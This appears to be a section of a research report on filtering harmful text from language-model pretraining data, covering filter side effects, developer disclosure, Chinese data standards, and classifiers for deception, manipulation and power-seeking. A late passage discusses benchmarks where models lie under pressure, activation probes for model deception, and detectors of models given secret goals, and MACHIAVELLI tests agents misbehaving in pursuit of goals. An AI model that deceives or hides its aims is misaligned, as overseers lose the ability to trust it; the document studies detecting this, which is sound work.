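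### What remains after filtering

The two quality filters removed far more text than the harm filters, but they raised the share of sentences flagged as harmful in the text that remained. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how many of the sentences flagged by word lists and toxicity classifiers passed each quality filter. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of the flagged ones. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones, which made flagged sentences about 26% more common in the text it kept.

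This matters because many corpora depend heavily on quality classifiers. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a search engine for two such corpora, so that anyone could search a whole dataset, rather than a small sample, for problem text. The first was a filtered version of FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb, which the SwissAI project had prepared for its own language model. They indexed its German, French, Italian and Swiss German text, about 1.5 terabytes, and searched it for terms from Weaponized Words, a dictionary of slurs and other offensive language.

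A term matched about 7,600 documents on average in both German and French, and about 5,900 in Italian. The real numbers may be higher because the team used Elasticsearch, a search program that by default stops counting at 10,000 matches. All of the averages are below that limit.

Documents that match a search for offensive words aren't necessarily harmful. The top results for a German phrase meaning roughly "shut your trap" included a joke encyclopaedia, a collection of sayings and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. One result came from a site with a pornographic address, which a simple filter on web addresses could have caught. The searches show that offensive words remain common after filtering, but they don't show how many of the pages are abusive.

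The second corpus was a version of FineWeb-Edu, which consists of pages that a classifier had scored as educational. The team searched part of it for false claims, including "vaccines cause autism". The top results for that exact phrase included a page that presented Japanese data as proof, another that asked whether vaccines cause autism and answered "No", and news reports about court cases. The educational filter had kept them all, and a phrase search cannot separate them, so a developer who deleted every match would also delete the corrections.

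### What developers disclose

Outsiders can test a filter only if they know which one a developer used. In a survey, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers became more open about their filtering and then less so. The developers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful text in pretraining data. Later teams filtered for it, and some published their filters and data. Most developers of recent models do not publish theirs, although the makers of Dolma and RedPajama do. The survey lists ten models whose reports did not mention filtering for harm, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and an early version of Claude. Google's report on Gemma states only that the team used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content. Stranisci and Hardmeier think that developers have lost interest in filtering pretraining data and rely on post-training instead.

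Beam, from late 2026, fits this pattern. Reflection says its future filtering will detect individual harms. This implies that Beam's filters, which removed sexual content and personal information, mostly did not target other specific harms such as hate speech or fraud. The company describes its safety filtering in one paragraph and does not explain how the filters identified text to remove, how much they removed or whether they changed the model's behaviour.

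The same document is much more open about quality filtering. It gives the amount of web text, excluding languages other than English, left after each step:

| Step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| After sorting by subject | 111.0 trillion |
| After removing near-duplicates | 52.7 trillion |
| After applying rules | 19.5 trillion |
| After applying classifiers | 9.7 trillion |

Reflection also tested a standard set of quality rules on the technical web pages it chose to keep. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of three subjects: mathematics, code, and science and engineering. This is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the distinct text in Beam's pretraining data. To avoid this loss, Reflection first sorted pages by subject and then used different rules for each. The report doesn't include a similar test of what the safety filters deleted by mistake.

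The company could have measured its harm filters in much the same way. To compare quality filters, it computes

e = (q_kept − q_all) / r

Here *q_all* is the average quality score of all the text, *q_kept* is the average for the text the filter keeps, and *r* is the share of tokens it removes. A filter that deletes text at random has an expected score of zero. Replacing the quality score with a safety score would give the safety gained per unit of text lost. On that scale, the OpenWebText filter in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test would score below zero. A single score would not show which groups lost the most text, so a developer would also need to publish losses by dialect and subject.

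### Who defines harm

All of these measurements depend on someone's definition of harm, and definitions differ. *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* is a draft Chinese national standard for the data used to train generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The draft covers physical safety and disinformation, which many Western developers would also include, but it also calls for censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of its full text when it published the translation.

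A related Chinese standard sets out how AI companies must oversee their training data and their models' output. According to CSET, it lists more than 30 risks, including some that are familiar in other countries, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, and others that concern China's political system and history.

The government also helps supply training text. On 15 September 2026, the Cyber Security Association of China released the Basic Corpus of the Chinese Internet 4.0, according to IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026). The central government's internet regulator guided the work, and companies including Baidu, iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu contributed. The announcement describes the data as trustworthy and strictly processed, but does not explain what the processing removed. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) suggests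 that the removed material may have included ideologically suspect text, but offers no direct evidence. Political screening would fit the regulator's role and the draft standard, although neither proves that it took place.

The corpus is too small to determine what a large model learns. It holds 120 gigabytes, and a Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so it contains at most about 40 billion characters if the text is uncompressed. Large models train on trillions of tokens. The standards could have a much greater effect, because they also apply to the rest of a developer's training data.

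A developer could enforce such a standard with the same tools that remove hate speech. They would only have to change the training examples for a classifier, or the prompt for a language model used as a judge, to target criticism of the government. Precision and recall measure how closely the filter follows its labellers' definition, so high scores would not show that the definition is good.

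## Can classifiers detect deception, manipulation or power-seeking in human writing?

Classifiers can often detect that a passage describes deception or an attempt to gain power, but they can't reliably detect that its writer is lying. For manipulation, the best trained classifiers beat simple guessing by about ten percentage points, and only on dialogues where all the human judges agreed.

A developer who wants to filter out "deception" could mean text that deceives its reader, such as a fake hotel review. The developer could also mean text that describes deception, such as a report of a fraud trial, or text that recommends it, such as a guide to writing fake reviews. These categories overlap less than one might expect. For example, a man who truthfully boasts on a forum about cheating his customers is describing deception but being honest with his readers, and a fake hotel review usually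 doesn't mention deception at all.

Where a classifier can find evidence also depends on whether a text discusses deception or is itself deceptive. Descriptions and recommendations of deception are in the text, as are the dangerous instructions that filters for weapons knowledge look for. But a hotel review is fake because the writer never stayed at the hotel, which is a fact about the writer rather than the text.

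### Deception

People are poor at spotting lies because they tend to assume that others are honest. Annotators therefore can't reliably label texts as deceptive, so researchers usually have to get the labels from the writers. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) uses labels from the writers for DeFaBel, its three collections of short arguments.

They count a text as deceptive if it misrepresents what its author believes, whether or not it is accurate. Someone who argues that the Earth is flat is honest if they believe it and deceptive if they think it is round. A true statement can also be a lie if the person making it thinks it is false.

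For the first German collection, the team took questions that many people answer wrongly and used a survey to find 30 statements on which beliefs differed, such as one about whether eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. Participants wrote a convincing argument for an assigned statement, then reported whether they believed it. This produced 1,031 texts, 643 of them deceptive.

One weakness of this design is that people who argue for a claim sometimes come to believe it, so a belief they report afterwards may not be the one they started with. In a second German collection and an English one, participants chose from a list of ten statements the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one against it. To raise the stakes, the team promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that their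 texts would appear in a public forum. The two collections contain 968 German and 804 English texts, half of them deceptive.

Psychologists have proposed many verbal signs of lying. Liars supposedly say "I" less often to distance themselves from the lie, give fewer details of time and place, and use simpler sentences because lying takes mental effort. Velutharambath and colleagues measured more than 50 such cues. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant correlation between any cue and deception in any of the three collections.

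Some cues correlated weakly with deception in four older English datasets. The strongest correlation was 0.30, between the word "I" and honesty in a set of opinions on controversial issues. This cue accounts for about 9% of the variation. The cues were also inconsistent across datasets. A standard software score for "authentic" language correlated with honesty in two sets of opinions but with lying in a set of single sentences on any subject.

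The team then trained and tested classifiers on each dataset separately, holding out some topics for the final test. They fine-tuned BERT-family models, small language models that researchers often turn into classifiers. They also prompted larger models without training them. Mistral-7B did best overall of the first four they tried.

| What people wrote | Always guessing the commoner label | Fine-tuned BERT-type model | Prompted Mistral-7B | Share of lies Mistral-7B caught |
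|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFaBel, first German collection | 57% | 57% | 45% | 8% |
| DeFaBel, second German collection | 50% | 55% | 46% | 3% |
| DeFaBel, English | 50% | 53% | 51% | 15% |
| Opinions on moral issues and a friend (CrossCultDe) | 50% | 62% | 49% | 21% |
| Opinions on controversial issues (DecOp) | 50% | 78% | 62% | 28% |
| Plans for the coming week | 55% | 70% | 57% | 9% |
| Single sentences on any subject | 51% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

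On the first German collection, the fine-tuned model matched guessing because it labeled every text deceptive. None of the other trained classifiers beat guessing by more than five points on any DeFaBel collection. The English test set has only 150 texts, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a weak signal, but probably not a strong one.

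The better results on older datasets are hard to interpret. On CrossCultDe, the fine-tuned model scored 70% in cross-validation, where training and test texts could share a topic, but 62% on new topics, so it had evidently learned some features of the topics rather than of lying. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the high scores on DecOp also reflect regularities in how its makers collected the texts. They did not run the most direct check, which would have been to train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another. A classifier that relies on cues would probably transfer badly, since the cues change between datasets.

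The prompted models failed differently, calling nearly everything in DeFaBel truthful even though the prompt defined deception as intentional misrepresentation and stated that intention mattered more than accuracy. Their explanations show that they mostly judged whether a claim sounded right. Mistral-7B approved both a text arguing that camels store fat in their humps and one arguing that they store water, calling each accurate.

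Changing the prompt mostly changed which kind of error the models made. When the team gave Mistral-7B some similar examples and asked it to reason step by step, it correctly labelled all the deceptive texts in the first German test set but none of the truthful ones. Larger models did little better. GPT-4o scored between 50% and 55% on the English collection across six prompts. Newer models are much more capable, but one limit will remain however capable models become.

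### Why a lie can leave no trace

Suppose two people post the same sentence, and only one of them believes it. Any classifier given only the sentence must assign both posts the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them.

More generally, let *p(x)* be the share of people writing a text *x* who do not believe it. The best possible classifier picks the more likely label and is right with probability

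max(p(x), 1 − p(x))

Its overall accuracy is the average of this quantity over all the texts it sees. Verbal cues help only if lying changes what people write. If honest and dishonest writers produce a given text equally often, *p(x)* is 0.5 and no classifier, however large, can do better than chance on it.

Lying had little chance to affect the writing in DeFaBel, because everyone was trying to persuade, the subjects were factual ones where the arguments for both sides are familiar, and participants could revise before submitting. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that liars and debaters use the same techniques in persuasive writing, so their texts may be indistinguishable. The theories about mental effort also fit speech better than writing, because a speaker has to invent the lie on the spot.

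These participants arguably weren't lying, since a researcher had asked them to argue against their own view and they had nothing to hide or lose. Someone who invents a hotel stay or conceals a fraud has to make up details, and may leave more traces. The team accepts that lies with serious consequences could look different, but has not tested them. Still, much web text is more like DeFaBel than like a police interview, because advertisers, paid reviewers and forum users write at leisure, often in a persuasive style, and few face any penalty for insincerity.

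These results suggest a problem with Clarke's proposal to have a language model score passages for deception. The model would probably give a high score to a trial report that discusses lying throughout and a low score to a fluent lie. A filter using these scores might then remove many descriptions of deception while keeping most deceptive text.

### Manipulation

Researchers can ask people to label manipulation because it is partly visible in a conversation, where a reader can see one person flatter, threaten or shame another. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Its examples come from a collection of more than 220,000 exchanges in 617 film scripts.

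Most film dialogue is not manipulative, so the researchers first asked GPT-4 Turbo to search the scripts for candidates. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged, and only 464 were manipulative, a precision of 34%. They then trained a classifier on these checked examples and used it, along with a list of 175 phrases common in manipulative talk, to select candidates. Three students from a pool of 17 labelled each one.

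After a quality review, 4,000 dialogues remained. Agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative was 0.596 by Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers. All three students agreed on 2,915 dialogues and labelled about 69% of these manipulative.

On a test set of cases on which all the annotators agreed, a program that always answered "manipulative" would have scored 69%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 65.7% without examples and 72.4% with three. A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, an older open model from Meta, scored 76.8%.

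The prompted models' main error was to flag too much. Of 899 dialogues that all three students had called non-manipulative, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 and Llama-2-13B flagged 879. Wang and colleagues noticed that swearing and general rudeness often misled GPT-4. They also fine-tuned models on seven existing datasets about toxicity and mental health, but this training mostly didn't carry over to detecting manipulation. The best of these models reached 72.7%, and one trained on hateful comments from Fox News readers flagged none of the dialogues. A developer therefore can't expect a toxicity filter to also catch manipulation.

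*Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models and more natural speech. Its dataset, ReaMent, contains 5,000 dialogues from transcripts of unscripted web videos. Three people again labelled each dialogue. Annotators first had to score at least 85% on a sample from MentalManip, which presumably selected people who already shared its makers' idea of manipulation. Even so, the kappa for agreement between annotators was only 0.52.

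The team also trained small models with the help of Llama 3 70B, which wrote extra dialogues and explained why each one was or wasn't manipulative. The accuracy figures below cover only the dialogues that all three labellers agreed on, while kappa covers each full dataset.

| | MentalManip | ReaMent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Film scripts | Web videos |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.596 | 0.52 |
| Share of dialogues with unanimous labels | 73% | 67% |
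| Always answering "manipulative" | 69% | 70% |
| Best large model, prompted | 75% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 71% (GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek-R1) |
| Best small model, trained for the task | 79% | 81% |

On the ReaMent dataset, GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek-R1 were barely better than a program that always gives the same answer. The best trained model, based on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini, caught 392 of 472 manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 46 of 199 others. It had only about four billion parameters, so training on relevant examples evidently mattered more here than size. But the test left out the third of the dataset that people found hardest, and it contained a far higher share of manipulation than ordinary web text does.

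Labelling becomes harder when people have to name the kind of manipulation. For *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) collected 220 conversations from transcripts of *Survivor*, a reality show in which contestants plot to vote each other out. Each conversation has at least three speakers, and about half are non-manipulative. Five students chose among 11 techniques and a "non-manipulative" label, and their agreement was 0.429 (kappa). This isn't directly comparable with the figures above, which come from a yes-or-no question.

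| Label | Average number of the five students who agreed |
|---|---|
| Non-manipulative | 3.0 |
| Brandishing anger | 2.8 |
| Persuasion or seduction | 2.6 |
| Presenting self-interest as service to a cause | 2.5 |
| Playing the victim | 2.3 |
| Intimidation | 2.3 |
| Shaming or belittling | 2.2 |
| Evasion | 2.0 |
| Rationalisation | 2.0 |
| Denial | 1.9 |
| Accusation | 1.8 |
| Feigning innocence | 1.8 |

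Each technique appears in only nine to twelve conversations, so small differences in the table mean little. But the labels at the bottom all require judgments about facts outside the conversation, which is also why lie detectors fail. Anger is much easier to recognise from the text, but to recognise feigned innocence, a reader has to know that the speaker is guilty. Similarly, a false denial can use the same words as a true one, and an accusation may be fair.

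Khanna and colleagues tried to improve detection with a two-stage prompt. The model first lists what each speaker says and does, then infers the speakers' attitudes and names any manipulation. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 27% with a plain prompt to 42%. But about 48% of the conversations in the dataset are non-manipulative, so if an answer must match the labels exactly to count as correct, a program that always answered "non-manipulative" would have done better. The method may still be useful for explaining a judgment, but these results don't show that it is reliable enough to filter text.

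All three datasets show one speaker manipulating another, as when a screenwriter invents a bullying husband without meaning to manipulate anyone. A sales page with a made-up deadline, or a recruiter's post aimed at lonely teenagers, is meant to manipulate its reader, and it may include no second speaker whose reactions reveal the tactic. Developers probably most want to find pages like these, but the experiments don't measure how well a classifier would find them.

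### Power-seeking

The main source of labels for power-seeking is MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023 to test whether AI agents behave badly in pursuit of a goal. It has 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the player reads a passage and chooses what to do, and labels record the consequences.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* explains how the benchmark measures power, which it defines as the ability to influence the state of the world. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, list four kinds: physical power, measured as energy in watts; money; influence over other characters' well-being; and social influence. Each scene has a number for each kind. If a player goes through the games *k* times, the player's power score is

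Power = (1/k) × Σ (E_physical + E_money + E_well-being + E_social)

Here each *E* is the sum of one kind of power over all the scenes in a playthrough, and Σ adds up the playthroughs.

This definition is broad enough to include a character who earns a wage, because they gain money, and a doctor who treats a patient, because they influence well-being. That may be sensible in a game, where the question is whether an agent gains more power than it needs. But a web text filter based on this definition would flag business news and hospital memoirs along with stories of coups. The benchmark has separate labels for ethical violations such as deception, manipulation and killing, and a developer would probably need to combine them with the power labels.

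Mujtaba and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to predict the labels from a scene and a possible choice. They left out training examples on which crowdworkers had disagreed. On games not used in training, accuracy averaged 88.8% across power, harm to others and ethical violations. Accuracy can mislead when a trait is rare, but recall averaged 89.6%, so the classifiers found most of the examples labelled with these traits.

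This is the best result for any trait discussed here, and it comes from text that describes actions. A typical choice in a game states what the character will do, so the classifier does not have to infer a hidden motive.

As a second, indirect test, the team used the classifiers to steer game-playing agents away from one trait at a time. The table shows how much of each trait the agents displayed, on a scale where an agent that chooses at random scores 100. The last column is for an agent that had access to the true labels.

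| Trait to avoid | Classifier makes the choice | True labels guide the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 92 | 39 |
| Influence on well-being | 90 | 64 |
| Physical power | 89 | 56 |
| Manipulation | 76 | 30 |
| Deception | 65 | 34 |
| Social influence | 58 | 31 |
| Killing | 50 | 30 |

The method turns classifier scores into probabilities of choosing each action, which may explain part of the gap between the columns. The differences between rows are more informative. The classifiers removed about half of the killing but hardly reduced the pursuit of money, although the true labels show that the agent could have avoided most of it. The classifiers therefore seem to perform poorly on some kinds of power, which the average accuracy doesn't show.

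The labels are part of the difficulty. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called Jev on 44 benchmarks of bad behaviour by AI models, including four built from MACHIAVELLI. Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, gives a probability for each answer to a question instead of writing text. For MACHIAVELLI, it received a scene and two options and had to judge which was the misbehaviour.

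The team audited the benchmarks and found that the labels for all four MACHIAVELLI tests depended on annotations that Jev did not receive. Suppose a player can accept or decline a duke's invitation. The label might record a gain in social influence because the duke offers the player a post at court, but neither the scene nor the option mentions this. A detector could therefore get the item wrong without misjudging the text it was given. ModernBERT may have partly overcome this by training on other scenes from the same benchmark, where it could learn what such choices tend to lead to.

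Results from other benchmarks support the idea that missing facts are the main obstacle. In one test, Jev judged whether a response had leaked private information. Giving Jev the list of secrets raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95, while more specific questions raised AUROC on the typical benchmark by only 0.006. With a single general question, Jev had a median AUROC of 0.886 over 31 benchmarks. These exclude MACHIAVELLI because it used a different form of question, so the median isn't evidence about power-seeking in stories.

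### From descriptions to recommendations

None of these experiments tested whether a classifier can find text that recommends deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power. This should be easier than detecting lies, because the advice is stated in the text. A language model would probably recognise an explicit guide to defrauding pensioners, for example.

Less explicit cases would be harder. A negotiation manual may advise readers to conceal how much they are willing to pay, and a fraud-prevention course may explain how a scam works so that people can avoid it. A novel can make a swindler's life look attractive without recommending it. To separate these texts from the guide, a classifier has to judge what the writer approves of, and someone has to decide how much approval counts as a recommendation. High accuracy on MACHIAVELLI's scenes doesn't show that a classifier can judge approval,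 because the labels record what a character does, not whether the author endorses it.

### Why results on AI-written text may not carry over

Much recent work on detecting deception concerns text that AI models wrote themselves. Several of the deception benchmarks that Guo and colleagues used compare a model's statement with what the model believes, measured by asking it separately. If the model gives one answer when asked plainly and a different one under pressure, the benchmark counts the second as deceptive. This is close to DeFaBel's definition, but the method is hard to apply to web text because it depends on questioning the same model as often as necessary, and someone curating a web corpus can't question whoever wrote a ten-year-old blog post.

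Activation probes depend even more on access to the writer. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, rather than the text itself. If a model asserts a statement that it represents internally as false, a probe may detect this. Text written by a person comes with no such activations. A curator could run the probe on a model that is reading a web page, but the activations would come from that model. They might help find descriptions of deception, such as a story about a liar, but would not show what the page's author believed.

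Detectors of hidden intentions face a similar problem. A researcher can give a model a secret goal and check whether a detector finds it in the model's output. The researcher then knows for certain which outputs came from a model with a secret goal, but a detector trained on them learns how that particular model behaves when it has one. People hide their aims in other ways and for other reasons, so a detector that works on models would still need to be tested separately on human writing.

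Even the datasets of human language described here don't closely resemble a pretraining corpus. They consist of arguments people were paid to write, film scripts, television and video transcripts, and games. The DeFaBel texts and the ReaMent dialogues are typically about 70 to 90 words or tokens long, whereas a web document may run to thousands and may quote a liar in one paragraph and rebut the quotation in the next. To test a classifier on such documents, a developer would first have to label a sample of them. Readers could label descriptions of misconduct and, with less agreement, manipulation. To label lies, they would need information about the writers that the documents don't contain.

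## Why are these categories hard to label, and what makes labels usable?

The same passage can promote a behavior, condemn it or merely report it, so people and classifiers often disagree about how to label it. Traits such as deception are also rare enough in web text that a classifier with a small error rate can flag more pages wrongly than correctly. Labels become usable when the definition is narrow enough for people to agree on it and the classifier almost never flags ordinary pages.

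### Depiction and endorsement

Suppose three documents contain the sentence "Tell her the account is frozen and she must move her savings today." A swindler says it to his partner in a novel, a prosecutor reads it to the jury in a court report, and a fraud manual gives it as an instruction to the reader. Only the manual endorses the fraud, but a classifier that relies on the sentence will treat all three documents alike.

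Philosophers make a related distinction between using words and mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could make this distinction in counterspeech, which is writing that challenges hateful or false claims and often quotes them. GPT-4 mistook the quotation for the writer's own view in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation. When asked to detect hate speech or misinformation directly, it wrongly flagged 9% and 10% of the replies, respectively. These mistakes were more than three times as common on texts where GPT-4 had confused use with mention. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors, and newer models probably make fewer.

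A classifier can also learn the form of a bad text without learning what is wrong with it. "My cardiologist says I should take this pill" and "an actor who plays a cardiologist says I should take this pill" both appeal to authority, but only the second gives a poor reason. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) tested a fallacy classifier on sound arguments that followed the same patterns as fallacies. The classifier wrongly flagged 30 of 53 arguments (57%) that human judges had confirmed as valid, compared with 17% of the harmless examples in the original benchmark. A deception filter tested only on fraud manuals and recipes could have the same weakness, so its test set also needs court reports and fraud warnings.

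### Other reasons for disagreement

Sometimes a page doesn't contain the fact needed to label it, as with the fake hotel review. A rubric, the written definition that labellers follow, can avoid this problem by basing the label on something visible on the page, such as an instruction to deceive someone.

Long documents often need more than one label. In a thread about renting a flat, 40 posts may give sound advice and one may explain how to forge a reference. If developers filter the thread by a single label, they either discard the advice or keep the forgery instructions. They can label passages or even single tokens instead, but a short passage provides less context for judging its purpose.

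Small classifiers may not process the whole document. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes one that works from a summary of a page's first 512 tokens, or about 380 words. It was nearly as accurate as a slower model at judging how time-sensitive a page was, which the opening usually reveals. Its accuracy was 17.4% lower than the slower model's at identifying the type of document, which depends more on the whole text. A classifier like this would miss a forged reference near the end of a long thread.

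Irony and exaggeration are hard to label because the writer doesn't mean the words literally. "Lie to the auditors, that always ends well" is a warning against lying, and "I'd kill for that job" means the writer wants the job very much. The moderation policy tested in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) therefore allows crude language used as exaggeration or a figure of speech, unless it attacks a person or group. Slang is harder to cover in a policy because its meaning varies between communities and changes over time.

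A translated rubric is not enough for labelling text in other languages, because social norms also differ. Bargaining that seems ordinary in one culture may seem manipulative in another. A developer needs labellers who know the culture as well as the language, and such people may be hard to find for languages with fewer speakers.

Some traits are good or bad depending on the setting. A poker guide teaches bluffing, but the players have all agreed to a game that involves it. A politician's memoir may describe decades of seeking power by winning elections. A rubric for power-seeking should therefore specify wrongful means as well as the pursuit of power, for example "gains control over others by force, fraud or evading lawful limits". Graded scores, such as the safety scale used for the SafeLM models, can record how serious a case is, but someone still has to define what counts as serious.

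### The base-rate problem

Even a clear definition may produce poor labels when the trait is rare. Suppose a corpus has one billion documents and 0.5% of them have the trait. A classifier finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The table compares it with a classifier that also finds 80% but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

| | 5% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
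| Documents with the trait | 5 million | 5 million |
| Rightly flagged | 4 million | 4 million |
| Wrongly flagged | 49.75 million | 0.995 million |
| Total flagged | 53.75 million | 4.995 million |
| Precision | 7% | 80% |

With the first classifier, a developer who deleted every flagged document would lose about 12 harmless documents for each harmful one. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

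Precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Here *p* is the share of documents with the trait, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags. In this example, *F* has to be below about 0.4% for most flagged documents to have the trait. Raising recall to 100% with *F* still at 5% would lift precision only from 7% to 9%.

Ignoring the effect of rarity is called the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that precision depends on how common a trait is in a way that measures like AUROC don't, so AUROC can hide the problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) shows the effect with detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, a single detector would have a precision of 57%, but a combination of several detectors would have only 13%, because its false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

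Wrong flags tend to fall on harmless pages that resemble harmful ones, such as fraud warnings and accounts by victims of abuse. A developer with text to spare might accept losing 5% of the harmless documents at random, but a filter that makes these errors could remove most of the text on a subject while barely changing the size of the corpus. Poor precision does even more damage if the developer uses the flags as training labels. If 93% of the documents tagged "deceptive" were not deceptive, a model trained on them would learn little about deception from the tag.

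### Producing labels at scale

The usual procedure starts with a rubric and ends with an audit of what the filter removed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the early steps. The team wanted to label 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They began with 53 categories and cut them to 28. Each category had a description and up to 12 positive and negative examples, with reasons. In three rounds, people and a language model labelled the same messages, and the team revised the rubric wherever the labels differed.

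The model, a version of Google's Gemini 3, scored each message from 0 to 10 for each category. The team counted scores of seven or more as a match for most categories, but raised the threshold to nine for the most serious ones to improve precision. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.566, close to the 0.613 between human labelers. A much higher score against these labels would be hard to interpret because the labelers themselves agreed only at 0.613.

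To label a whole web corpus, developers usually train a small model to imitate a large one. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes how the company Essential AI labelled 23.6 billion documents, or 24 trillion tokens, by subject, type and quality. A model with 32 billion parameters labelled a sample of 104.6 million documents, and the company trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on those labels. The small model worked 50 times as fast, partly because it wrote an average of 51 tokens per document instead of 791. Labelling the whole corpus took about 90,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip).

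*Organize the Web* describes training a small classifier on a million labels from an inexpensive model, then on 80,000 from a much larger one, which reduces the number of labels needed from the larger model.

Essential AI checked the 32-billion-parameter model's labels against those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not against human labels. The average kappa on random pages was 0.88 for broad subject but 0.52 for technical correctness. Labelling deception is more like labelling technical correctness than labelling subject, because a labeller often needs facts that the page doesn't contain. Two models can agree because they make the same mistake, so a developer still needs human labels.

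To set the cut-off, people read documents with a range of scores and find the score above which most flags are right. For the audit, they read random samples of what the filter removed and what it kept. The kept documents are harder to check because few of them are harmful. In the example above, the filter misses one million harmful documents among the roughly 950 to 995 million it keeps, so a random sample of 1,000 kept documents would contain about one. Auditors should therefore read more of the documents that scored just below the cut-off, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

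The table estimates the cost for a trillion tokens. It assumes:

- 1,000 tokens per document, as in Essential-Web, so one billion documents
- $2 per GPU-hour and $50 per hour of human work
- two readers for each checked document, at six minutes each
- Essential AI's speeds for both models
- 12 billion tokens of labelled text to train the small model, an amount that gave Essential AI similar agreement to 82 billion

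| Step | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rubric | Three people for two weeks | $12,000 |
| Label a sample with a large model | 12 million documents, 2,400 GPU-hours | $4,800 |
| Check the labels against people | 2,000 documents, 400 hours | $20,000 |
| Train a small model | Ten trial runs of 50 GPU-hours | $1,000 |
| Label the corpus | One billion documents, 3,750 GPU-hours | $7,500 |
| Set the cut-off | 1,000 documents, 200 hours | $10,000 |
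| Audit the result | 2,000 documents, 400 hours | $20,000 |
| **Total** | | **$75,300** |

These rough figures leave out engineers' salaries and any repeats of the process. Human judgment makes up more than 80% of the total cost, so cheaper chips would not reduce it much. Using the large model on every document would take about 200,000 GPU-hours and cost $400,000. Under these assumptions, any company that can train a large model can afford a serious attempt at labelling, but writing a definition that people apply consistently is harder.

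### HarmFormer

In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft tried to separate discussion of harm from harmful intent. They gave each web page one of three labels for each of five kinds of harm. "Safe" pages do not involve the harm, "Topical" pages discuss it, and "Toxic" pages promote it or help people do it.

| Harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots | Praise for terrorism |
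| Ideological harm | An article on why people believe the Earth is flat | Health disinformation |
| Sexual content | Clinical advice on sexual health | Graphic exploitation |
| Illegal activities | A lesson in ethical hacking | A guide to financial fraud |
| Self-inflicted harm | A recovery programme | Content that romanticises suicide |

To build a test set, the team used GPT-4o to find about 50,000 possibly harmful pages among a million from Common Crawl. Two experts labelled 491 pages, chosen to include all five harms and unrelated pages. Their agreement was 0.77 by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The team then refined a prompt, called TTP, until GPT-4o's labels matched the experts' reasonably well. On toxic pages, GPT-4o reached 0.87 precision and 0.79 recall with this prompt.

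GPT-4o used this prompt to label three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The team selected 258,000 of them, leaving out most of the safe pages, to train and test HarmFormer, a 149-million-parameter classifier that takes in up to 1,024 tokens. The table shows how well each system identified toxic pages. The TTP column compares GPT-4o's labels with the experts' labels, and the HarmFormer columns compare the classifier's labels with GPT-4o's.

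| Harm | TTP F1 | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall | HarmFormer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any toxic label | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

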